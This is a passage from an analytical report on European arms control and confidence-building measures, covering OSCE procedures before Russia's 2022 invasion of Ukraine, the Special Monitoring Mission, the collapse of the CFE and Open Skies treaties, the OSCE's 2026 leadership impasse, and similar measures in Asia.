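Ukraine sent its request on 7 April. Ukrinform's *Ukraine initiates new OSCE meeting over Russian troops at border* reports that Russia refused to give details and denied that it was carrying out any such activity. Russia then boycotted the meeting on 10 April, and Ukraine asked for another. Later that month Russia announced a withdrawal, but it was only partial, and Ukrainian diplomats later complained that the Russians had left military equipment near the border. In May Russia let Swiss officers inspect an area in the Voronezh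 and Belgorod regions. Only OSCE governments can read the officers' report, according to Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe*.

### The last weeks before the invasion

In November 2021 Russia again moved thousands of troops towards Ukraine. In January 2022 Latvia asked to inspect parts of the Bryansk and Smolensk regions. Russia declined, reportedly because of Covid-19, although it had accepted a Swiss inspection eight months earlier, also during the pandemic.

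The procedure for unusual activities then ran almost exactly to its timetable.

| Date in February 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania ask Belarus about Allied Resolve, a joint exercise with Russia that starts the next day |
| 11 | Ukraine asks Russia about its forces near the border and in Crimea |
| 13 | Russia's 48 hours run out, and Ukraine requests a meeting |
| 14 | Belarus meets the Baltic states and other participants |
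| 15 or 16 | Representatives of 44 states meet to question Russia, which is absent. (Canada and Ukraine give different dates) |
| 18 | All participants may attend a joint session, and Russia is absent again |
| 24 | Russia invades Ukraine from the north, east and south |

Belarus replied that the exercise was too small to require notice. Its diplomats came to the meeting, but the Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the delegation of Belarus* (2022) said that attending did not mean accepting the use of the procedure. Estonian officials found the answer insufficient, and Defense News' *Ukraine joins Baltic nations in OSCE query of Russian troop movements* (2022) said the Baltic effort "went nowhere". The effort may have helped slightly, since Belarus and Ukraine agreed on the day of the meeting to observe each other's exercises. Ten days after the meeting, Russian troops advanced from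 Belarus towards Kyiv.

Accounts differ on whether Russia answered Ukraine. Davis writes that it missed the deadline. In an interview published by Embassy Life, the Russian side said it could have ignored a request that called Crimea "temporarily occupied", but had replied that it was conducting no "unusual" activities. Canada's delegation also referred to a Russian response, which it thought made no attempt to address Ukraine's concerns. Russia probably did reply, but said nothing useful. It called the request groundless and described the troop movements as scheduled exercises, according to TASS's *Ukraine's request for consultations under Vienna Document groundless*.

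The OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022) records that on 18 February Ukraine put the Russian forces around it at between 126,500 and 150,000 troops, with more than 1,800 tanks. Even the lower figure was 14 times the number of troops under a single command that requires notice. Canada complained that Russia regularly inspected other countries but did as little as possible when others had questions. About 20 delegations spoke, and the meeting lasted two hours and ten minutes.

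### The Special Monitoring Mission

By then the OSCE had had monitors in Ukraine for almost eight years. All 57 participating states agreed to the Special Monitoring Mission on 21 March 2014, though Russia declared that the mandate did not cover Crimea.

The monitors were unarmed civilians who had to gather information on security, establish the facts about incidents, and help people on the two sides talk to each other. Separatists, backed by Russian forces, soon held parts of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, together called the Donbas. The Minsk agreements, two ceasefire deals of September 2014 and February 2015, also gave the mission the job of checking the truce and the withdrawal of heavy weapons. The mission began with about 100 monitors. By December 2021 it had around 1,300 staff, more than half of them monitors.

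Unlike inspectors under the Vienna Document, the monitors travelled without official escorts. They patrolled in armoured vehicles, mainly by day. Fixed cameras filmed the most violent places at night, and drones covered ground that patrols could not reach. The mission published a report almost every day, listing the place, time and type of the incidents its staff had seen or heard.

Each explosion or burst of gunfire counted as a ceasefire violation. The table shows how the number of violations changed. Its figures come from the Kyiv Post, Ukrinform's *OSCE SMM's freedom of movement restricted 22 times over past two weeks* (2021) and an OSCE status report (2021).

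| Period | Recorded violations | Average per day |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019 | 299,633 | 821 |
| 2020, before the truce of 27 July | about 129,600 | 623 |
| 2020, after the truce | about 5,200 | 33 |
| 25 January to 7 February 2021 | 1,697 | 121 |
| 29 November to 12 December 2021 | 7,322 | 523 |

These totals are rough. They leave out shots that nobody from the mission saw or heard, and a new camera could raise the count without any increase in the fighting. A pistol shot also counts the same as an artillery shell. But the sharp fall in the summer of 2020 and the return of heavy firing a year later are too large for these flaws to explain.

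Monitors often could not go where they wanted. In 2020 they were blocked or delayed almost 850 times, not counting restrictions due to mines, and about 96 per cent of those cases occurred in areas outside government control, according to Ukrinform's *SMM faced freedom of movement restrictions almost 850 times last year*. The mission's drones had trouble on both sides of the line. In the two weeks covered by Ukrinform's February 2021 report, drones were shot at four times, once in government-controlled territory, and probable jamming affected 33 flights.

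The work was also dangerous. Armed groups seized two teams of four monitors in May 2014 and held them for about a month. In April 2017 an American paramedic, Joseph Stone, died when a mission vehicle hit a mine in separatist-held territory. A Ukrainian staff member, Maryna Fenina, died during the shelling of Kharkiv in March 2022.

The states had to renew the mission's mandate every year by consensus. Russia agreed each time until 31 March 2022, five weeks into the invasion, when it refused and demanded that the mission close (Liechtenstein, 2022, *Russia blocks mandate extension of OSCE monitoring mission to Ukraine*). Nearly 500 foreign observers had already left the country. The OSCE (2022) announced the closure on 28 April, after weeks of talks about alternatives. Pro-Russian forces arrested some of the mission's local employees and tried them for espionage, according to Vindobona's *Russia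 Hides Its Operations in Ukraine From the OSCE*. In September 2022, a court in occupied Luhansk sentenced two of them to 13 years in prison.

### How well did the monitors do?

The mission was best at establishing facts. Before it arrived, diplomats in Vienna had little except rival statements from Kyiv and Moscow. Its reports gave them a common record that no OSCE government could dismiss as another's propaganda, because the staff came from more than 40 countries, including Russia. In August 2018 one of its long-range drones filmed convoys of lorries crossing between Russia and separatist territory at night, on a dirt track without a border post. The mission reported the crossings but did not say whose lorries they were.

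Many Ukrainians disliked this restraint. They thought the monitors treated the attacker and the victim alike by listing explosions without naming the culprit, and they distrusted the Russian citizens among the monitors. The mission answered in the OSCE's status report, "We do not conduct investigations, but report on facts". Without this restraint, it probably could not have worked on both sides of the line. The reports were also less neutral in content than in tone. In 2020, for example, 87 per cent of the weapons that monitors found where the Minsk agreements banned them were in occupied territory.

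The mission also did useful local work that rarely made the news. Pumping stations and power lines lay along the front, and repair crews could not reach them under fire. Monitors asked commanders on each side to stop firing for some hours, then stayed nearby while the crew worked. At Stanytsia Luhanska, people had to climb over a broken bridge to cross the line until both sides pulled back in 2019 and workers rebuilt the bridge. This work mattered more than the violation counts to pensioners who crossed to collect their money. The monitors continued to watch the area afterwards.

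There is little sign that monitoring restrained the armies. Daily violations fell from 623 to 33 when the truce of July 2020 began, but the same mission had been monitoring before then. The drop probably came from commanders ordering their men to stop shooting, an order they could reverse just as quickly. Monitors recorded 44 violations on 19 December 2021 and 583 the next day (OSCE, 2021). Monitoring could not make either side want a truce, but it may have helped the quiet months last by letting each side see whether the other was complying.

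The mission could not have prevented an invasion. Its staff were unarmed, and most watched a front line of about 420 kilometres inside Ukraine while Russia assembled its army elsewhere. A separate, much smaller OSCE mission had monitored two Russian border checkpoints until Russia ended it in the autumn of 2021.

Western specialists blamed limited access and resources for the mission's weaknesses. Schmidt wrote in the mission's second year that it could have verified the Minsk agreements with full access and enough trained people and equipment. In a statement carried by TASS, Russia's foreign ministry noted both achievements and "shortcomings" and hoped that the OSCE would learn from them. The Polish foreign minister, Zbigniew Rau, who chaired the OSCE in 2022, defended the mission in Ukrinform's *Mandate of OSCE mission in Ukraine not extended due to Russia's position*, crediting it with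 eight years of objective information and relentless work to ease the effects of the conflict. His defence is reasonable, since the mission had stated in its own leaflets that stopping the fighting was up to the sides.

### Warning without a response

In the earlier probability example, a missing notice raised the estimated chance of an attack. Russia's empty replies in February 2022 should also have raised it, but by less than hindsight suggests, because Russia had replied in much the same way in April 2021 and had not invaded that spring. Russia's refusal to admit Latvia's inspectors was perhaps the better clue, since it had accepted inspections after its earlier build-ups in 2014 and 2021.

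Governments had warning of the invasion. American officials had been predicting it for weeks, and anyone could buy satellite pictures of the camps. Davis concludes that the Vienna Document made it possible to draw attention to the build-up but not to reverse it or prevent the attack. The failure was different before the 2008 war in Georgia. According to Schmidt, an observation flight in April of that year and an inspection in June both detected unusual military preparations in Georgia, but nobody took them seriously.

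In 2022 many governments took the signs of an invasion seriously but had no response strong enough to deter Russia. The OSCE could offer only another meeting. On 18 February, Ukraine's delegation asked the other states not to stop at a list of recommendations, "which Russia most likely would ignore anyway", and to work out concrete steps in Brussels and their own capitals. Western governments had threatened sanctions and sent some weapons, but President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine. Russia evidently judged that it could withstand the sanctions and the military aid to Ukraine.

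A procedure like this one lets a government raise a suspicion as a formal question with a deadline, and shows 44 governments at once if no answer comes. The governments have to decide beforehand what they will do if the deadline passes, and convince the suspected state that they will do it.

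## Why did the OSCE and European arms control seize up after 2007?

Until 2007, a treaty limited how many tanks and artillery pieces Russia could keep in Europe and let foreign inspectors count them. Russia then stopped applying it, so when Russian troops gathered around Ukraine in early 2022, Ukraine could only ask Moscow to explain the buildup. By then, the OSCE also had no agreed budget.

### The treaty of 1990

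Members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact negotiated the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 20 months. Unlike the Final Act, it was legally binding. It covered the land from the Atlantic to the Urals and set the same limits for both groups.

| Weapon | Limit for each group | Limit for any one country |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 |
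| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 |

The limits covered the weapons an army needs to seize ground quickly, and were meant to make a surprise attack across Germany impossible. They required much larger cuts in the East, which had more tanks by both sides' counts. In 1988 NATO counted about 51,500 Warsaw Pact tanks in Europe and 16,400 of its own. The Pact's figures, published two months later, were 59,500 and 30,700.

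Every December each government sent the others a list of its units, their weapons and their locations. Inspectors named the site they wanted to see only after landing, which left little time to hide anything. The host could refuse an inspection only if the site was not on the list. Inspectors also watched crews cut up, crush or blow up surplus weapons. By the November 1995 deadline, governments had destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

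Moscow had moved tens of thousands of other weapons behind the Urals before it signed. It also claimed that the limits did not cover three army divisions it had just handed to the navy, and gave way in 1991 after the other signatories objected. In the mid-1990s Russia wanted more armour near Chechnya than the treaty's regional limits allowed, and the others agreed in 1996 to relax those limits. While the governments wanted to keep the treaty, they could settle disputes like these.

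### Enlargement upsets the sums

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe balanced NATO against the Warsaw Pact, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved eight months after the signing. The Soviet successor states divided the Soviet weapons allowance among themselves in 1992. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999, and Bulgaria, Romania and Slovakia followed in 2004, but all six formally remained in the treaty's eastern group.

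| Countries, as of 2004 | Tanks allowed |
|---|---:|
| NATO's 16 members of 1990 | 20,000 |
| Former Soviet allies now in NATO | 6,850 |
| Russia | 6,400 |
| Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova, Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan | 6,750 |

NATO's members could now keep 26,850 tanks between them, more than four times Russia's allowance. They owned far fewer and were still getting rid of more, so the table exaggerates the danger to Russia. But the treaty still counted Polish tanks with Russia's, which no longer made military sense. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which also joined NATO in 2004, had never signed it, so it did not limit the forces NATO might send there.

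NATO had tried to reassure Moscow in 1997 by stating that, in the conditions of the time, it saw no need to station "substantial combat forces" permanently on its new members' territory, but the two sides never agreed on what "substantial" meant.

### The adapted treaty and the Russian garrisons

Thirty governments signed a revised treaty in Istanbul in November 1999. It replaced the limits on the two groups with limits on each country's own forces and further limits on all forces in its territory, including foreign ones. New countries could join, which would have brought in the Baltic states. It also confirmed that foreign troops needed the host country's consent.

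That last point affected Russia, which still had soldiers in Georgia and Moldova. At the same summit, Russia promised to leave Moldova by the end of 2002, to close two bases in Georgia by July 2001, and to negotiate about two more. NATO's members then refused to ratify the new treaty until Russia had kept these promises. Russia replied that the promises were a separate matter between it and the two countries.

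Russia did much of what it had promised. It withdrew its heavy weapons from Moldova and had left its main bases in Georgia by November 2007, although Georgia disputed whether one in Abkhazia had closed. But well over a thousand Russian soldiers stayed in Transnistria, a breakaway strip of Moldova, along with some 20,000 tonnes of old ammunition. Only Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine approved the revised treaty, and it never came into force.

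### Sixteen years of decay

In July 2007, President Vladimir Putin signed a decree suspending Russia's participation in the original Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, effective that December. Russia complained that NATO had expanded beyond the treaty's limits, that the United States planned bases in Bulgaria and Romania, and that the allies would not ratify the adapted version of the treaty. The original treaty let a country withdraw on 150 days' notice, but had no provision for a country to remain a party and stop complying.

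Early in 2008 NATO proposed parallel steps, in which its members would begin ratifying the adapted CFE Treaty while Russia dealt with its remaining garrisons. Russia's war with Georgia that August ended any realistic chance of such a deal. Russia then recognised Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent and kept troops in both, so the dispute over consent to those troops became one about whether Georgia or the two breakaway governments had the right to give it.

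The other parties kept sending Russia their military data until November 2011, when the United States and its allies stopped. Russia quit the treaty's consultative meetings in 2015 and withdrew from the treaty on 7 November 2023. The same day, NATO announced that its members in the treaty intended to suspend it, and the American suspension took effect a month later. By then, the inspections were mostly between friendly countries.

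### Open Skies and the Vienna Document

A second treaty, Open Skies, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's entire territory. They signed it in 1992 and flew more than 1,500 missions after it came into force in 2002. A country had to give 72 hours' notice of a flight, the host's officers travelled on board, and any member could buy copies of the pictures. The pictures were most useful to governments without their own satellites.

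Russia limited Open Skies Treaty observation flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, and barred them from a strip along the borders of Abkhazia and South Ossetia. The first Trump administration cited these restrictions when it announced in May 2020 that the United States would leave the treaty. Several European allies publicly regretted the decision. Russia asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not share their images with the United States, did not get the assurances it wanted, and left in December 2021.

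Neil Holland, the British ambassador to the OSCE, recounted some of this history in a speech published by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO), *Russia has violated the security architecture it helped create* (2026). He mentioned Russia's restrictions and its departure from the treaty, but not that the United States had left a year earlier. Russia had already broken the spirit of the treaty when the United States left.

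Governments had meant to update the Vienna Document at least every five years, but the 2011 version is still the latest. In 2019 more than 30 states backed a draft with lower thresholds and more inspections, which would have closed some of the gaps Russia had used in 2014. Russia refused to negotiate on it as long as NATO's policy was to contain Russia. Since the invasion, as the FCDO notes, Russia has also stopped sending the yearly data on its forces.

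### An organisation short of money and leaders

The OSCE's 57 states must all agree on its budget, senior posts, field missions and chair (the country whose foreign minister runs the organisation for a year), so any state can block any of these decisions.

The OSCE's missions suffered first, because their mandates expired unless every participating state agreed to renew them. Russia let the monitoring of its border with Georgia lapse at the end of 2004 and refused to extend the main mission in Georgia after the 2008 war. It also refused to extend the monitoring of the two border checkpoints in 2021 and the monitoring mission in Ukraine in 2022. Other governments did the same, including Azerbaijan, which objected to the office in Armenia. That office closed in 2017.

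In July 2020 the OSCE's four most senior officials lost their jobs at once. Azerbaijan opposed another term for the official who monitored press freedom, and Tajikistan and Turkey opposed the head of the office that observes elections. Other states then withdrew their support for the remaining two. The posts stayed empty until December.

The states did not agree on a 2021 budget, of about €138 million, until August of that year, and they agreed on no budget for the next four years. The organisation ran on monthly payments at the 2021 rate while prices rose quickly. In late 2023 it almost had no chair for 2024, because Russia would not accept Estonia. Malta took the job a few weeks before the year began.

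### Ways around a veto

Foreign ministers created an exception to the consensus rule in January 1992. If a state committed "clear, gross and uncorrected" violations, the others could act without its consent, a procedure known as consensus minus one. They could take only political steps, and only outside that state's territory. They used the procedure that July to suspend Yugoslavia over the war in Bosnia. A year later the Yugoslav government refused to let CSCE monitors stay in Kosovo and two other regions unless it got its seat back, and the monitors left.

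The procedure has been useless against Russia because all the other states would have to agree, including Belarus. Even if Belarus changed sides, the others might hesitate, because they would gain a unanimous condemnation but lose the only regional security body that includes both Russia and Ukraine.

Under the Moscow Mechanism, which the states adopted at a human rights conference in Moscow in 1991, only ten states are needed to send up to three independent experts to investigate a serious human rights case, whether or not the target agrees. Forty-five states invoked it with Ukraine's support in March 2022. Six weeks later, the experts reported that Russian forces had shown clear patterns of violating the laws of war. They also found some violations by Ukraine, but not on a comparable scale. Russia declined to co-operate, and no penalty followed. The mechanism can therefore produce evidence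 without Russia's permission but cannot make Russia act on it.

Governments can also fund programmes themselves. When Russia blocked the OSCE's project office in Ukraine, a group of donors funded a new programme there, which started in November 2022. This approach needs only willing donors and a willing host, so it would not have worked for arms inspections inside Russia, where the host was unwilling.

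### Lugano, December 2026

The OSCE was recovering a little in 2026. Its members adopted a budget for that year, the first in five years, and then one for 2027. They had not approved a budget so early in two decades, according to Corriere del Ticino's *L'OSCE saluta Lugano senza presidenza, «in gioco c'è tutto»* (2026). Teige (2026), in *Norway Is in the Running to Lead the OSCE*, puts the 2027 budget at €123 million. That is about a tenth less than in 2021, before allowing for inflation, so the agreement ended the budget dispute but funded less activity.

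States found it harder to agree on a chair. Switzerland held the post in 2026, and its foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, proposed choosing the chairs for 2027, 2028 and 2029 together, as the OSCE (2026) announced on 20 November. This again relied on issue linkage, since a government that disliked the first name might accept it to get the second. Armenia, Austria, Azerbaijan, Cyprus, Georgia and Norway said they were willing to serve. The Swiss government reported that a large majority of states supported its plan, but a majority was not enough under the consensus rule.

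Foreign ministers met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December. The American and Russian ministers stayed away, according to the AFP report in Noovo Info's *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence* (2026). 凤凰网's *仍未敲定2027年轮值主席国，欧安组织或将陷入运转困境* (2026) reports that Cassis had called on those two countries to take the lead in finding a compromise. He also warned of complete paralysis, according to Keystone-ATS in La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026).

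The meeting ended without a chair for 2027. Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss official who closed it, told delegates that without a chair there would be no Permanent Council, no committee meetings, no decisions and no special representatives. The Permanent Council is the weekly meeting of ambassadors in Vienna at which Holland had given his speech eight days earlier.

The deadline is 31 December. Before the meeting, Euronews' *OSCE set to elect its presidency amid war and mistrust* (2026) had named Azerbaijan as a possible compromise. Afterwards, Norway's foreign minister offered that Norway would chair the OSCE in either 2027 or 2028 as part of a wider agreement. *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that talks were due to continue in Vienna the following week.

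At the Lugano meeting, Norway, Switzerland and Britain also asked all states to explain their military activities through the existing channels. They requested a report in 2027 on how states use those channels, but there may be no meeting to receive it if no state takes the chair.

### Russian revisionism

Holland gave the simplest explanation when he told the Permanent Council, "The architecture has not failed. Russia has repeatedly chosen to violate it." He listed the agreements, from the UN Charter to the Vienna Document, and pointed out that Russia had freely negotiated and signed them all.

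The record since 2008 supports the view that Russian aims caused the breakdown. Russia seized or occupied parts of two neighbours, then tried to conquer one of them, and it vetoed the missions that were monitoring these conflicts. No limit on tank numbers could satisfy a government that wanted its neighbour's land. The explanation is weaker for the years before 2008. Russia ratified the revised treaty in 2004 and closed its bases in Georgia, which a government that wanted to overturn the arms control system had little reason to do. Russian aims also cannot account for Azerbaijan's veto in Armenia or for all the empty posts in 2020.

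If Holland is right, better procedures will not protect a forum from a major power that expects to gain more by force than by following the rules. The forum's other members should pay attention to that power's aims and treat small evasions of the rules as early evidence of what it intends.

### Moscow's account

Russian officials say Western governments broke a bargain during the same years. In their account, OSCE states promised in 1999 not to strengthen their own security at the expense of others, but NATO then expanded towards Russia, and the United States planned missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. Western governments had bombed Yugoslavia without the UN Security Council's approval, and later recognised Kosovo. They would not ratify the revised CFE treaty, and showed little interest in the European security treaty that President Dmitry Medvedev drafted in 2009. Russian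 officials also complain that Western governments used the OSCE to lecture former Soviet states about elections and human rights.

Deputy foreign minister Alexander Grushko, who led the Russian delegation in Lugano, repeated much of this there. He told the ministers that any reform of the OSCE would stay on paper unless the Western line changed fundamentally, according to *Идеи о реформировании ОБСЕ могут остаться на бумаге, предупредил Грушко* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. The agency's *Грушко рассказал об ухудшении ситуации на площадке стран ОБСЕ* (2026) reports that he accused NATO of deliberately making European security worse over the past year. He thought the OSCE could still have a future if states used it. But he told reporters that the West's "confrontational stance" had pushed it to the political periphery and that governments now dealt with the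 important questions elsewhere, according to Sputnik's *West's Stance Pushes OSCE to Political Periphery* (2026).

This is partly true. NATO and the European Union made the decisions that mattered most to European security after 1990, and Russia had no vote in either. Western governments also held up the adapted Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which would have answered several Russian complaints, because of a Russian garrison in Moldova that was too small to threaten any other country.

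Alongside the promise that Moscow quotes, the leaders in Istanbul confirmed that every state was free to choose its own security arrangements, including alliances, a right that Gorbachev had accepted for Germany in 1990. They did not settle what should happen when one state's choice of alliance made another feel less secure, so each side could quote the part it preferred, as with the frontiers in 1975. Poland and Estonia had asked to join NATO because they feared Russia, and the invasion of Ukraine persuaded Finland and Sweden to do the same. A grievance about Poland and Estonia joining NATO does not justify an attack on Ukraine, which had not joined.

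By Moscow's account, a major member loses interest in a forum if the stronger side makes its real decisions in a group that excludes that member. This can be true even if the excluded state exaggerates its complaints.

### The consensus rule

The OSCE's consensus rule does not fully explain the breakdown, though many people blame it because vetoes did the visible damage. States agreed on the Final Act, the Stockholm Document and the Charter of Paris under the same rule. It also had nothing to do with the end of the CFE and Open Skies treaties, which any member could leave on its own. Russia would probably not stay in a forum that could outvote it. РИА Новости's *В МИД назвали условия для возрождения ОБСЕ* (2026) reports that Grushko told a Lugano audience that respect for "genuine" consensus was paramount.

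After 1990, more decisions needed every state's agreement. In the 1970s the chair rotated automatically, and there were no missions to renew or permanent staff to appoint. The founders of the OSCE, expecting co-operation, added missions, permanent staff and a chair chosen by agreement, and made all three subject to the existing veto. An adversary could then stop the organisation's ordinary work by withholding its agreement, whereas before it could only block new promises.

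A new forum could avoid much of this deadlock without majority voting. Its members could agree at the start that the chair rotates automatically, that the previous year's budget carries over, adjusted for inflation, and that a monitoring mission continues until they agree to end it. New obligations would still need everyone's consent. Such rules would have prevented the OSCE's crisis over its chair, though they would not have protected its monitors in Ukraine from Russia's invasion.

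### A balance nobody wanted to keep

Arms control in particular may have failed because neither side needed it any longer. In 1990 both alliances feared a large war in Germany, and equal limits helped both. The limits ended the Soviet superiority in tanks, and they let Moscow cut an army it could no longer afford while preventing NATO from building up. Ten years later no NATO government expected a surprise attack across Germany, and most were reducing their armies anyway. NATO's actual forces were well below the limits, so the limits gave Russia little protection.

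The quarrel over Moldova fits this explanation well. In 1996, when governments still valued the treaty, they found a way around a bigger problem, Russia's excess weapons near Chechnya. After 1999, they failed to resolve a dispute over a few trainloads of ammunition and a small garrison. Western leaders would not set aside their principle about host consent to save the treaty, and Russia would not give up its foothold. Most likely, both sides thought they could do without the treaty.

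This explains why so little restrained Russia when it turned to force, and why the decay had begun before the wars. It doesn't explain why Russia invaded its neighbours, for which Holland's account is better. It also suggests that an agreement fixing a ratio between two camps will last only as long as the camps do, so its members need a way to revise the numbers without first settling every other dispute. Rivals over AI would need one sooner than the states counting tanks did, because AI companies can lose a lead within months.

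## Has the model worked in Asia or for cyber operations?

European governments designed their measures for two alliances facing each other on land across a fixed line. Since the 1990s, other governments have tried similar measures on China's land borders, in the Pacific, in forums that span much of Asia, and for cyber operations. They usually adopted the meetings and contact lists but left out the inspectors. The main exception is China's border with Russia and Central Asia.

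### The Shanghai agreement

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on the Ussuri river in 1969, and both countries kept large armies near the border for the next twenty years. After the Soviet Union broke up, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan negotiated with China as a single "Joint Party", so the talks still had only two sides. The five presidents signed an agreement in Shanghai on 26 April 1996.

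The text, in the United Nations' *Letter dated 13 May 1996* (1996), covers a zone 100 kilometres deep on each side of the border. Every December the two sides exchange figures for their troops and main weapons in this zone, and keep them secret from everyone else. Exercises may not exceed 40,000 troops on the eastern section of the Russian-Chinese border, or 4,000 troops or 50 tanks elsewhere. NATO had refused such a limit at Stockholm.

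The rules on openness are looser than Stockholm's. A government must give ten days' notice of an exercise with more than 25,000 troops, and must invite observers if there are at least 35,000. Neither duty can arise on the Central Asian border, because exercises that large are forbidden there. A government with doubts about its neighbour can ask for an explanation and expect a reply within seven days, or two in an emergency. The neighbour may then invite that government to visit the area, but only "at its own discretion".

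A year later the same five countries agreed to reduce their border forces. By 2017 they had held more than 30 meetings and 140 mutual inspections, according to the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (2017). The 1996 text contains no right of inspection, so the inspections probably took place under the later agreement. The count does not show what the inspectors found, but China has evidently let foreign officers inspect its border troops for two decades.

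As in Europe, relations had improved first. Beijing and Moscow had settled most of their border by treaty in 1991. China and India had not settled theirs when they signed a similar agreement in November 1996. According to a summary by ICPS, it requires notice of exercises above about 5,000 troops, a lower threshold than in the Shanghai agreement, and bans firing within two kilometres of the line between the armies. But the two governments disagree about where that line runs. In June 2020 their soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, and 20 Indians and at least four Chinese died. The ban on firing may have limited the deaths, but the agreement could not settle which side's troops were in the wrong place.

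### The United States and China at sea

In January 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. The *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety* (1998, "The World and Japan" Database) provides for an annual meeting of two or three days, working groups of specialists, and special meetings if both sides want one. Suggested subjects include search and rescue and how ships should communicate when they meet. The agreement does not require either side to announce any activity in advance.

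The agreement did not prevent a Chinese fighter and an American reconnaissance aircraft from colliding near Hainan in April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days.

In November 2014, when President Barack Obama visited Beijing, the United States and China announced two further understandings. One is the US Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities Confidence-Building Measures Mechanism*. Despite its title, it sets no size above which either side must announce an exercise. Its first annex covers explaining policy papers, speeches and strategies, and its second covers inviting observers to exercises. Invitations are voluntary, and the host decides what observers see. Neither government may share the other's notices with a third party, such as Japan, without permission.

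The other memorandum contains rules for safe encounters between ships and, since 2015, aircraft. Officers still discuss these rules at the meetings set up under the 1998 agreement. In Hawaii in November 2025, they reviewed encounters and how well each side had followed the rules, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting* (2025). They met there again in May 2026 (CGTN, 2026).

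### Cancelled talks

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. China held large exercises around the island and cancelled its maritime safety meetings with the United States. It also cancelled the Defense Policy Coordination Talks, a yearly meeting of defence officials. The 2014 memorandum schedules its annual review immediately before those talks, so the cancellation left the review without a date too.

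The Pakistani institute IRS dates the break in the maritime meetings from December 2021 to April 2024, so it began before Pelosi's visit and the cancellation prolonged it. During the break, in February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, and China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. The two countries had a telephone link for such calls, and in 2015 they had added a crisis annex to the memorandum. Under that annex, which the USC US-China Institute has published, officials are supposed to discuss the circumstances of all proposed calls at their annual review, but a minister can still decline a call.

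Working-level meetings may be easier to shield from political disputes. In November 2024 China refused a meeting of defence ministers because of American arms sales to Taiwan, yet the maritime meeting went ahead. The Vietnamese research site Nghien Cuu Bien Dong attributes this to the flexible, non-binding format. This is only one case, but a government protesting in public could plausibly still let a technical meeting go ahead.

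Cancelling a bilateral meeting lets a government show anger with few consequences. Washington did something similar in 2018, when it withdrew China's invitation to a large naval exercise over Chinese conduct in the South China Sea. But a Soviet walkout from Stockholm would have offended the 34 other governments there, including neutral ones that Moscow wanted on its side. A US-China dialogue on AI would be as easy to cancel as the maritime meetings.

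### Who gains from being watched?

Chinese officials have often argued that military transparency favours the stronger power. A strong country can deter others by displaying its forces, while a weaker one reveals what it lacks. They therefore prefer to explain intentions rather than disclose capabilities, and the 2014 annex on policy papers suits this preference.

Zhou Bo, a fellow of the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, described the same imbalance in *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* (2015). He wrote that China's military lagged well behind America's, but that the memorandum on encounters somehow treated them as equals. Zhang (2014), in *Breakthroughs in the US and China's New Military Relations*, an article for the Chinese newspaper Huanqiu, welcomed both memoranda as a foundation for new military relations. Neither writer opposed confidence-building, but the measures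 they praised were voluntary.

Beijing also objects to rules for safe encounters because they make American patrols near China's coast less risky. American ships and aircraft patrol there far more often than Chinese ones approach America's coast. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, told a conference in Singapore in June 2023 that the best way to avoid incidents was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away.

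The argument from weakness was reasonable in 1998 but is less convincing now. China has more warships than the United States, and it has not accepted stricter notification rules.

### Two Asian forums

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) founded the ASEAN Regional Forum in 1994. The forum has 27 participants, including the United States, China, Russia, India and both Koreas. Its 1995 concept paper set out a gradual move from building confidence to preventing conflicts, at a pace comfortable to all participants. Since 2000 the forum has published an annual security outlook in which participants describe the region as they see it.

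Its work on cyber security shows how slow that pace can be. Drawing on a 2014 workshop, Malaysia and Australia developed the idea of a directory of contacts. Pleil (2025), in *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, reports that governments began putting it into practice in 2018 and that 20 participants had named contacts by 2024. A new activity needs one sponsor from inside ASEAN and one from outside, and its proposal passes through five levels of meetings, up to foreign ministers. Any government that receives an enquiry through the directory can decide how to respond.

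The Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia (CICA), which Kazakhstan proposed in 1992, looks more like the CSCE on paper. Its 28 members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel, while the United States and Japan are observers. CICA adopted its current catalogue of measures in December 2024 (CICA, 2024). The catalogue suggests exchanging data on armed forces and budgets, sharing the CVs of senior officers, giving notice of exercises, and allowing observers. But the measures are "recommendatory in nature", and each state chooses which ones to apply. The states concerned have to agree separately on what to announce and when, and the catalogue does not provide for inspection.

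An undated CICA draft contains a phrase, marked with Israel's country code, that would have left measures to each state's "sole discretion". The final wording has much the same effect. An expert from the CICA secretariat wrote in The Astana Times in 2022 (*Kazakhstan Plays Leadership Role in Development of Military-Political Dimension of CICA*) that four of the ten military measures had entered the implementation phase. Only 15 of the then 27 members sent representatives to that year's military seminar. The expert warmly supports CICA and is unlikely to understate its progress, so his description of the military work as partly implemented is probably fair.

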